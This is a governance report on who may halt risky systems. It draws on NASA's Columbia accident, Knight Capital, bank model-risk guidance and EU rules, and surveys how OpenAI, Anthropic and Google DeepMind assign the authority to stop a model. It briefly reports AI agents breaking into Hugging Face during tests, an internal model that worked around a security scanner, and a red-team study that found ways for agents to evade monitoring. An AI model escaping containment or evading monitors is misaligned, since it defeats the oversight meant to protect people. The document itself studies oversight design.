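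The space shuttle programme's managers accepted the risk from foam breaking off the fuel tank, though hardly in a single deliberate decision. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* (2003) records that NASA's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the shuttle. But foam had hit shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem.

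The shuttle programme also had waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 hazards in its most critical category, and more than 36% of those waivers had gone ten years without a review. During Columbia's flight, the head of the Mission Management Team looked up the justification for continuing to fly after an earlier foam strike and called it "lousy" in an e-mail.

The board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would check whether a shuttle was ready to launch, oversee waivers and decide which events counted as anomalies. The authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted NASA's safety office to have independent funding and direct authority over shuttle safety, according to Spaceflight Now. Warwick quotes the reason given by Stephen Turcotte, a board member: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." NASA accepted the board's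 findings and promised to follow its recommendations.

This proposal goes further than the threefold division, because a waiver is a decision to accept risk and the board wanted to take waivers away from the programme. The board pointed to the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which separates technical authority from management and had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. It also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial rockets.

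Neither comparison isolates the effect of independence, because the organisations also differed in their budgets, equipment and missions. An authority with no responsibility for cost may also refuse risks worth taking. The insurer's risk officer, who is blamed only for faults, has the same bias. NASA's current rules are a compromise in which the manager accepts the risk, but an independent specialist must agree or refer the decision to a higher level.

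An independent authority could probably have obtained the images during the flight, but it is less clear that the images would have saved the crew. Managers told the board they could have done nothing about the damage anyway, though they had never studied whether this was true.

The power to stop would have been more useful before the launch, because a shuttle in orbit cannot safely just stop. Two flights earlier, foam had broken off the same part of the tank and hit a booster rocket. NASA launched the next flight, and then Columbia, without a convincing explanation for the foam loss. An authority that decided what counted as an anomaly could have delayed both launches. But its engineers would have known about the same 22 years of safe landings, and they too might have come to see foam loss as routine.

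### Sorting the failures

The cases involve five kinds of failure, and most combine several of them:

| Failure | OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 | Uber, 2018 | Columbia, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warning did not travel | Yes: July's leaders did not know what colleagues had seen | No: OpenAI knew of the doubts when it launched | Partly: most recordings went unwatched | Yes: engineers' e-mails did not reach the managers |
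| Someone saw the problem but could not or did not stop the system | Yes: on-call staff saw no need to stop the test | Yes: testers could only advise | No: the operator was not looking | Yes: engineers could not even get images |
| The same managers weighed the launch against the doubt | Unclear | Probably | Yes: the head of operations was also responsible for safety | Yes |
| No separate safety function existed | No, but its role before the break-in is unclear | Unclear | Yes | No: NASA had safety offices, but none was truly independent |
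| Safety staff depended on the people they checked | Unclear | Unclear | Not applicable | Yes |

OpenAI had an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board safety committee in 2026. It reports that its repairs went through these bodies, but does not describe any part they played in the June decision or the July restart.

A risk group with the power to stop the tests at OpenAI in July 2026 would have made little difference unless it knew what other staff had seen in May and June. A company with this problem should start by keeping a shared record of unexplained behaviour and requiring whoever approves a restart to read it. Such a record would not have helped with the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI already knew about its testers' doubts but trusted the users' ratings more. Someone with no stake in the launch date could have judged whether those ratings resolved the testers' concern.

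Uber first needed someone to watch the recordings and question the removal of safeguards. Even one safety manager would have helped, but would have needed protection from the pressure to put more cars on the road. NASA's experience after Challenger shows why. It created a new safety office at headquarters but left the funding of its other safety staff largely unchanged, so when foam hit Columbia's wing, the shuttle programme was still paying the people who were supposed to challenge it.

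## How frontier AI developers divide the duties

Since July 2025, Measure 8.1 of the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice has given companies that build the most advanced AI models a written template for dividing responsibility. The code's drafters expected its rules on serious risks to cover about 5 to 15 companies. The measure separates the executive who checks risk from those who run research and products, but it does not assign anyone the authority to stop a model.

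### Measure 8.1 of the European Code

The measure defines four roles, which match the threefold division only in part:

| Role in Measure 8.1 | Typical holder | Closest duty in the threefold division |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board | None, though it could hear appeals |
| Ownership | The head of research or head of product, and the managers under them | Residual-risk sign-off and detection |
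| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer or similar executive | Independent review, with no stated power to stop |
| Assurance | Internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate | None; checks the others |

The executive in this role monitors how the company assesses and reduces risk, rather than what a model does. The executive must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that could create the risk. Uber's head of operations, who was also responsible for safety, would not have met this condition.

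The Code presumes that a developer with this arrangement complies with the measure. Developers can choose other arrangements, but the presumption does not apply to them. It also applies to small and medium-sized companies that do not separate the roles, as long as one executive has the task of supporting and monitoring risk management.

Risk owners manage the response to serious incidents. Unless a company decides otherwise, the head of research or the head of product would therefore probably decide whether to halt a model, and both also have launch dates to meet. The chief risk officer could object but would have no right under Measure 8.1 to act on the objection.

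The Code is more specific about reporting to the regulator. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved, and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Measure 8.2 also requires the board and executives to ensure that people with risk duties have suitable staff, money, information and computing power. A risk officer could use these resources to build a strong case for a halt, but would still need someone else to order it.

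### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) describes a Safety Advisory Group made up of leaders from across the company. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews the evidence on a model and its safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company's leadership then decides whether to approve or reject the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and has had the authority to delay a launch since September 2024, Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*.

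As in the insurer's arrangement, the people who assess the risk do not accept it. But a group of company leaders may include people who run research or products, so it is not an independent function in the sense used here. Assigning the decision to "leadership" is also vaguer than requiring a named person to sign.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), rules out deploying a model whose residual risk is above an acceptable level. If the risk is acceptable, the company may approve the model for further development, internal use or release. It then records the justification that the European Code requires.

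The framework relies on response teams to investigate incidents involving models that are already running and, if necessary, contain them. An internal plan sets out how staff should judge severity and whom they should notify. The framework's section on incidents does not specify who on those teams may halt a model or who approves a restart. The protocol that OpenAI was still writing in August 2026 is meant to settle both questions.

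OpenAI has moved faster on the technical means of stopping AI systems. Its *Safety* newsroom page lists Control Room, a tool announced on 9 November 2026 for tracking and stopping AI workloads. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), reports that training takes place without internet access and that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, a model's output stops within 35 seconds of an order.

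The 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the hacking test, so a faster switch would not have helped. The automatic halt is more relevant to that failure because it does not depend on anyone recognising the danger, but it covers only the events that the monitors detect.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches Critical, its highest danger level, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first such model, Astra, which can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

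Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Permission to train would then be closer to a formal acceptance of the remaining risk, supported by evidence. OpenAI calls these early guidelines and is still working on a framework to codify them.

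*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the *Preparedness Framework* was under way, and that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team behind the framework, its Preparedness team, in July, but the company says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the newspaper is right, the advisory group may now depend more on evidence from the teams whose models it judges.

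The board committee's independence matters most when it disagrees with the executives. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) explains. Another campaign page, *OpenAI Report Card*, objects that nine of the 11 directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, also sit on the company's own board. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The overlap does not prove that directors would put profit first, but a director on both boards must judge delays that would hurt the company they also govern, so much depends on whether directors follow their legal duty.

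### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave deployment decisions to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" in charge of carrying out the policy. Before a deployment covered by the policy, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect directors. The policy did not require them to get approval from either body.

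In that version, Anthropic also promised emergency exercises, including one in which it would restrict access to a released model, but it did not name the person who would order the restriction. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, as The Next Web noted in a November report on the company's critics. The 2025 text is therefore evidence of how Anthropic divided the decision then, but a poor guide to when it would halt a model today.

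Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the response plan for a model that nears a dangerous level of ability goes to one or more internal councils for approval. In September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's framework named officers, but Google DeepMind's names councils, so it is harder to tell which person would answer for a wrong decision. Google DeepMind's framework also does not specify who would halt a model already in use.

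The three companies' documents were written mainly for a launch or for the moment a model gains a dangerous ability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds a similar emphasis across the industry. It lists commitments to halt development if worrying abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. Such commitments give little help to an engineer who sees an agent misbehaving at three in the morning and needs to know whom to call and what they may switch off without asking.

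Companies do stop internal models. OpenAI has described how it paused internal use of a long-running model in 2026 after the model worked around a security scanner. A pause like this shows that somebody could act, but staff can't learn from it who should act next time, when the person who made the decision may be away.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September. Evaluators had usually tested models from outside the company, which decided what they could report. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, the participating companies showed METR their most capable internal models and approved which non-public information it could disclose.

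Negotiations over the new arrangements were difficult. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets.

Two days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors for its own programme. Apart from METR, they are Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory; and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models. The terms differ:

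| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what an employee can see | Its own reports; Anthropic cannot veto them but can require narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples of models, test runs and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own findings, after redactions and possible delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential facts, but not merely because they are unfavourable |
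| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many past transcripts | A report on released models only, after redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of these evaluators has announced that it has the power to stop a model. They can influence a decision only by persuading the company or publishing their findings.

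Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of such an agreement. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December and can read models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and any that OpenAI refused. OpenAI must approve the staff and covers the computing costs, but it does not pay Transluce.

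Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. The models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested internally, so this rule could hide similar problems that the public needs to know about. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will still receive the complete findings.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people work at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training rewards models for undermining their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused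 to confirm something. This right may prove useful because readers who know where the gaps are can give the conclusions less weight.

Some researchers consider OpenAI's safety programme far weaker than what Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which also quotes his view that outside opinions on safety will become increasingly important. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but reaches the same conclusion about access, and thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

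The first assessments are also short. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear route for escalating concerns. The six-week assessment at OpenAI is far from continuous, although Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller one in early 2027.

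Evaluators without a veto can still influence how a developer monitors its systems. Before the November agreements, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs. It now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The Hugging Face break-in also gave OpenAI a strong reason to make this change, so the researchers' work does not fully explain it.

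### The White House accord

Governments have asked for less than the evaluators have. On 29 September 2026, AI companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of keeping those commitments.

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. On 3 December the White House set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for these steps and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

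The companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor who starts on time will at first have no agreed minimum to check against. The deadlines also leave open what the auditors may see and publish, and whether anyone in the new safety teams may halt a model. A company could meet the first deadline by renaming an existing team. As with the chief risk officers that the Dodd-Frank Act required at banks, the appointments alone may change little. Much will depend on whether the January standards specify powers as well as job titles.

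### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

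The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can have a good safety reason to talk to an evaluator and still send it something the company's rules forbid sharing. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what their instructions were, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff who did not work on safety. The public statements do not settle these points, so they are equally weak evidence for and against the claim that OpenAI punishes dissent.

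OpenAI wrote the rules on sensitive information, investigated the alleged breach and dismissed the safety staff involved. Even if it acted properly, colleagues who could not see the evidence had reason to become more careful about what they told an evaluator. A company can reduce this caution by agreeing beforehand what staff may share and by letting someone outside management review any dismissal.

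European rules would offer only limited help in a similar case. Under the Code of Practice, a sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company does not retaliate against people who give the competent authorities information about serious risks. It is doubtful that talking to METR, a private nonprofit, would count. OpenAI's November programme includes rules on assessors' discussions with employees. Clear rules could protect staff who follow them, but they also give the company more control over what staff can usefully say.

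### Evaluators and supervisors

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) argues that none of this amounts to supervision. It defines control as an effective ability to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and intervene in time, with someone answerable for failing to do so. An evaluator may be able to detect a problem and challenge a decision, but without the power to intervene, it cannot stop a training run.

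They take up Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners and point to three features of bank supervision that the company's plan lacks:

- The bank cannot stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it, because the money comes from the state or from a levy.
- The supervisor has a known series of steps, from a question to a warning to an order.
- The last step is a power to act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

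The argument is strongest on the third feature. A company has reason to heed a warning from someone who can give it orders, even if no order follows, but it can accept the bad publicity and ignore an evaluator who can only report findings. Apollo Research has since become one of the evaluators, and its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

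The November agreements have narrowed the gap a little on the other two features. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and it can raise disputes about access or redactions with OpenAI's executives and then with the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a launch. But the committee belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI, so the final decision stays within the same group of organisations.

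Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that participating companies pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to pay supervisors. A concern would go to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could block three kinds of action:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power;
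- releasing a model above a stated level of ability;
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to contain them.

The third would have covered the July 2026 tests only if someone had noticed the agents getting out. A supervisor with this power would therefore need its own access to the monitors.

Companies are not expected to accept all this at once. Under the proposal, each would begin by publishing who holds each power, who can override it, and whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop the system. An admission that a company has never stopped anything would be preferable to a description of its process. Publishing this information requires no agreement with competitors and no new law, and it would fill the largest gap in the companies' own documents.

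They also want companies to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A review as long as Apollo's four months may end after the company has replaced the model. Comparing build and review times can show whether a company is starting new work before anyone has resolved the questions left by the last model, but it cannot show that a model is safe, since a long review can still be a bad one.

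Three of the four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend, so they could benefit if companies adopted it. Their evidence is mostly a list of fifty older practices, from football referees to quarantine. These examples show that an independent veto is a familiar idea, but not how often it prevented harm. The paper includes some cases where the practices it holds up as models failed. The Swiss bank supervisor, for example, had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

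### The case against an outside veto

The companies accept more outside scrutiny than they did a year ago, but have not given any private evaluator a veto. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for a law that would put evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training, though he opposes a general pause. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports independent assessments, stronger public institutions to test models before release, and controlling the pace of development through both joint company action and government intervention. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in September that Amodei's first proposals pointed in the right direction but the details needed work, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

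One objection is that nobody yet knows how to judge the risk well enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies seldom make safety claims in a form outsiders can verify. Suppose a week's pause costs 20 million dollars and the feared harm would cost 2 billion. By the formula used for the insurer, the company should pause if the chance of harm exceeds about 1%. If the evidence cannot distinguish 0.1% from 10%, two honest supervisors could make opposite decisions, and the company could not predict which decision it would get.

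However, the company's own executives face the same uncertainty, and they also gain from going ahead. Poor evidence is a good reason to make a veto temporary and require a written explanation, but a weaker reason to leave the whole decision with the people who want to go ahead.

If one developer accepts a veto and its rivals do not, it may lose its competitive position without making the world safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest that the strongest powers take effect only after a set number of companies have signed. They also concede that a company facing a costly stop could withdraw from a contract or move the work abroad, and that lasting supervision will need a law. Large companies could absorb the costs of such a law more easily than small ones, and the law would not bind developers in other countries.

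A supervisor could also be wrong, slow or captured. It would depend on the company for information and probably recruit from the same small group of experts. It might order too many halts, like an insurer's risk officer whom the company blames only when something goes wrong. The paper proposes a short emergency stop that only the independent body can extend, a fast appeal, fixed terms of office, and a published record of every override. These rules reduce the danger of a bad veto, but they take time.

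In an emergency, the company's own on-duty staff or software should therefore still handle the initial stop. An outsider is better placed to decide less urgent questions, such as whether a halted system may run again or a much larger training run may begin, because taking a few days to consider evidence does less harm in those cases.

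## How banks, trading firms and other users of AI divide the duties

Banks wrote down who may restrict a computer model well before AI companies did. In April 2011 two US supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the statistical models banks use for tasks such as estimating loan losses. It recommended giving risk staff the power to restrict a model's use, which the European Code does not give a chief risk officer.

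### Ownership, controls and compliance

Under the OCC (2011) guidance, the business unit owns the model. The model owner is responsible for its use and performance, makes sure it has passed the bank's checks, and tells the risk staff about new or changed models. The risk staff handle *controls*, which means they measure the risk, set limits and manage independent reviews. The OCC writes, "Control staff should have the authority to restrict the use of models". *Compliance* refers to processes rather than a third group of people. These processes check that owners and risk staff both follow the bank's policies.

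At the insurer, the head of claims would be the model owner and the model-risk group would be the control staff. The engineers would have no separate role, because the guidance makes the owner responsible for proper development.

To "restrict" a model may mean less than to halt it. Elsewhere, the guidance advises banks not to use a model with significant deficiencies, or to use it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies are fixed. It does not say who imposes the ban. Because senior management must take "prompt remedial action", a bank could let its risk staff limit a model's use but leave the decision to halt it to executives.

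Risk staff could also let colleagues use a model before its review was complete. The guidance called for limits on such exceptions, including a deadline for the review.

*Effective challenge* is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to change the outcome. Under the guidance's section on validation (in a copy from the FDIC, a third bank supervisor, 2024), reviewers should generally not have built or used the model, and should have no stake in whether it passes. Separate reporting lines can help, but independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes". One sign that reviewers have influence is that the bank has repeatedly changed models, or how it uses them, because of their reviews.

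The insurer could apply that test to its own risk group. Suppose one update in ten needs correcting and the group catches half of those. It would then have only about a 5% chance (0.95^60) of finding nothing to correct in 60 reviews. A group with that record is probably missing faults or failing to get them fixed, unless the engineers' updates are unusually good.

The guidance also asked banks to study *overrides*, cases in which staff ignore or reverse a model's output. If staff often do this, or if their reversals consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision. An insurer can collect the same evidence with little extra work because its claims handlers already record their reversals.

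### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2, which appears in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The main differences are:

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Depends on incentives, competence and influence | Depends on expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change |
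| Quality of validation | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority to challenge | Depends on rigour and effectiveness "rather than on organizational structure" |
| Power to restrict a model | Control staff should have it | No equivalent sentence |
| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Excluded as "novel and rapidly evolving" |
| Banks it mainly concerns | Those with at least 1 billion dollars in assets | Those with more than 30 billion dollars in assets |

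SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe practices.

*Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, explains why the agencies changed their guidance. Banks had spent heavily on fixed review cycles, documentation and separate departments, and industry feedback suggested that they were applying the old guidance more rigidly than its drafters intended. This was a particular problem for small community banks, which may use only a few simple models and gain little from controls designed for banks with thousands.

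The exclusion of generative and agentic AI is more contentious. An opinion column, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), accepts that the old rules fitted large language models badly and slowed careful use of them, but objects that supervisors removed the framework without replacing it. When several agents work on one process, each may act on another's mistake, and the new guidance leaves unclear who is responsible for the result. The column predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank monitors and challenges its agents.

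Banks therefore still have to control these systems, but must work out how from their general risk practices. Because of the exclusion, a bank that replaces a statistical loan model with an AI agent moves from a system the guidance covers to one it does not, even though the agent can do more without supervision. The supervisors plan to ask banks for information about their use of AI, which may lead to new guidance.

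The case for playing down organisational structure is stronger, because the appointments required by the Dodd-Frank Act changed little. But that case concerns only the quality of a review. A reviewer who proves overnight that a model is faulty still needs someone with the right to switch it off. Losing the sentence about restricting models therefore matters more than losing the advice on reporting lines. Under the new text, reviewers should have enough influence to bring about change, so a bank can still give them the power to restrict models, but it could also decide that persuasion is enough.

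### The kill function in trading law

Trading firms in the European Union have less choice. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets binding rules for firms whose software decides on or places orders in financial markets. Britain carried the regulation into its own law when it left the EU. This makes a sharp contrast with the American guidance for banks, though trading software and loan models pose different dangers. The regulation divides the duties as follows:

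| Duty | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Detection | The trader in charge and an independent risk function both monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| Stopping | The firm can immediately cancel any or all orders that have not yet gone through |
| Restart | After a set number of repeated executions, the system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on |
| Approval | A person chosen by senior management authorises each new algorithm and each substantial update |
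| Checking | The risk function writes a yearly validation report, internal audit checks it, and senior management approves it |

Compliance staff must at all times either have direct access to the *kill functionality*, the power to cancel orders, or be in contact with someone who does. Contact is weaker, because a compliance officer who can only telephone a trader may have to persuade them to act. The regulation reduces one risk of relying on the telephone by making firms test their emergency contacts, including those for use outside trading hours.

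The law requires a kill switch, but each firm writes its own policy on who may use it and when. Compliance staff need only a general understanding of the algorithms, but must stay in continuous contact with people who know them in detail. Risk and compliance staff must also have enough authority to challenge the traders.

The regulation differs most from the threefold division in detection, which the threefold division leaves to the team that built the system as part of daily monitoring. Under the regulation, two groups watch the same trading, and the risk function counts as independent only if it does not report to the trader and can challenge them. Paying two groups to watch makes sense when a fault can cost millions of dollars a minute. A fault at the insurer costs only about 2,800 dollars a minute, but copying serious alerts to the risk group gives much of the same protection for less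 money.

Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, so a firm may be left holding shares it never meant to buy. It must also plan how to manage those shares and how to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. Like the insurer's restart, submitting an order that the controls have blocked needs two approvals. The risk function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. The exception applies only to a specific trade, for a limited time.

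### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The American broker Knight Capital had no such switch-off rule for the software that sent its orders to stock exchanges. On the morning of 1 August 2012, the software made faulty trades for about 45 minutes, which cost the company more than 460 million dollars. These details come from *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), issued by the SEC, the US securities regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

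Knight had written new code for the software and installed it over several days. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on the old code, so orders carrying that signal switched it on again. In 2005 Knight had also moved the function that notified the old code when an order was complete, without testing the old code again. The server therefore kept buying and selling long after it had filled each customer's order.

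From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that named the software and reported the error "Power Peg disabled", which referred to the old code. The market opened at 9:30, so staff had nearly an hour and a half to investigate. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived or use them to diagnose the fault after the market opened.

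When trading began, senior staff saw a large and growing position in one of Knight's accounts. The account had a limit of 2 million dollars, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight had unwanted positions of about 6.65 billion dollars, counting purchases and sales together. At the average pace at which those positions grew, the limit would have been reached, and a working control triggered, within about a second.

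Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, who tried to find the fault while the software was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This activated the old code on those servers too and increased the losses. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Very weak evidence of a fault would have justified disconnecting the software. If Knight's loss built up evenly, it grew by about 10 million dollars a minute, or about 102 million in ten minutes. If a needless ten-minute disconnection would have cost 1 million dollars, then by the insurer's formula Knight should have disconnected once the chance of a serious fault passed about 1%. The growing position alone should have raised Knight's estimate of that chance far above 1%.

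The SEC's account doesn't describe anyone refusing to stop the software in order to protect profits, so the case provides little evidence about engineers' incentives during an emergency. It is better evidence for two other rules. Staff should stop a faulty system before trying to repair it, and software should enforce the limits when a fault develops too fast for people to respond. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, which makes their absence elsewhere harder to excuse.

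The company's reviews also had a conflict of interest, because the control group that checked Knight's safeguards needed approval for its work from a senior member of the business unit concerned. These reviews never considered whether the order software might malfunction. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send faulty orders.

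An American rule already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, and Knight's staff had concluded that the company complied. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the yearly certificate that the rule required. Because of a drafting error, the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying, not that its controls complied, and the chief executive did not notice. Nobody had told the chief executive what could go wrong, so the signature added no protection.

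### When someone else built the system

Knight's engineers could at least open their own code. A company that buys an AI system often cannot, and its vendor cannot see what happens to the customers. If the insurer bought its claims agent instead of building it, the two companies would have different evidence and different ways to stop the agent:

| | Vendor | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Can see | The model, its tests and its updates | Its own claims, reversals, appeals and payments |
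| Usually cannot see | Whether the insurer should have paid a claim | The code, the training data and faults at other insurers |
| Can stop | The model, or one version of it, for all its customers | The agent's access to its own payments and policy records |

The insurer and the vendor cannot take over each other's duties. If the agent misreads a clause that only this insurer uses, the vendor has no reason to notice, and withdrawing the model from all customers would be excessive. If an update makes the model easy to deceive with forged invoices, the insurer can protect itself but not the vendor's other customers.

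Sharing results would help both the insurers and the vendor. If fifty insurers each rechecked 100 claims a day and reported their findings, the vendor would hear of an error that affects one claim in 10,000 about every two days. With only one insurer reporting, it would hear of one about every hundred days. The insurers may be reluctant to share, since they would be reporting their mistakes to a company that also serves their competitors.

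A user of AI remains responsible for it even when a vendor supplies the system. Under the European trading regulation, a firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for meeting the rules and must know enough about the software to do so. The 2011 American guidance told banks to ask vendors for test results and known limitations, and then to check the model against the bank's own outcomes. It also advised banks to keep as much knowledge as possible in-house and to plan for a vendor that withdraws its model or goes out of business. SR 26-2 keeps the principle that bought models need validation and monitoring, but gives less detail.

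The contract with the vendor should cover what the insurer could otherwise arrange with its own engineers. The vendor should give notice before changing the model, because a new version cancels the head of claims' signature. It should also keep the previous version available for a time, warn the insurer about faults found elsewhere, and have someone on call at night. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get all this, but it can still control the agent's payment password so that it can stop the agent without the vendor's help.

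### What Article 26 asks of users

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act gives duties of its own to the organisation that uses a high-risk system, which the Act calls the *deployer*. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and give them the support they need. If the system presents a risk, the deployer must inform those concerned and suspend its use.

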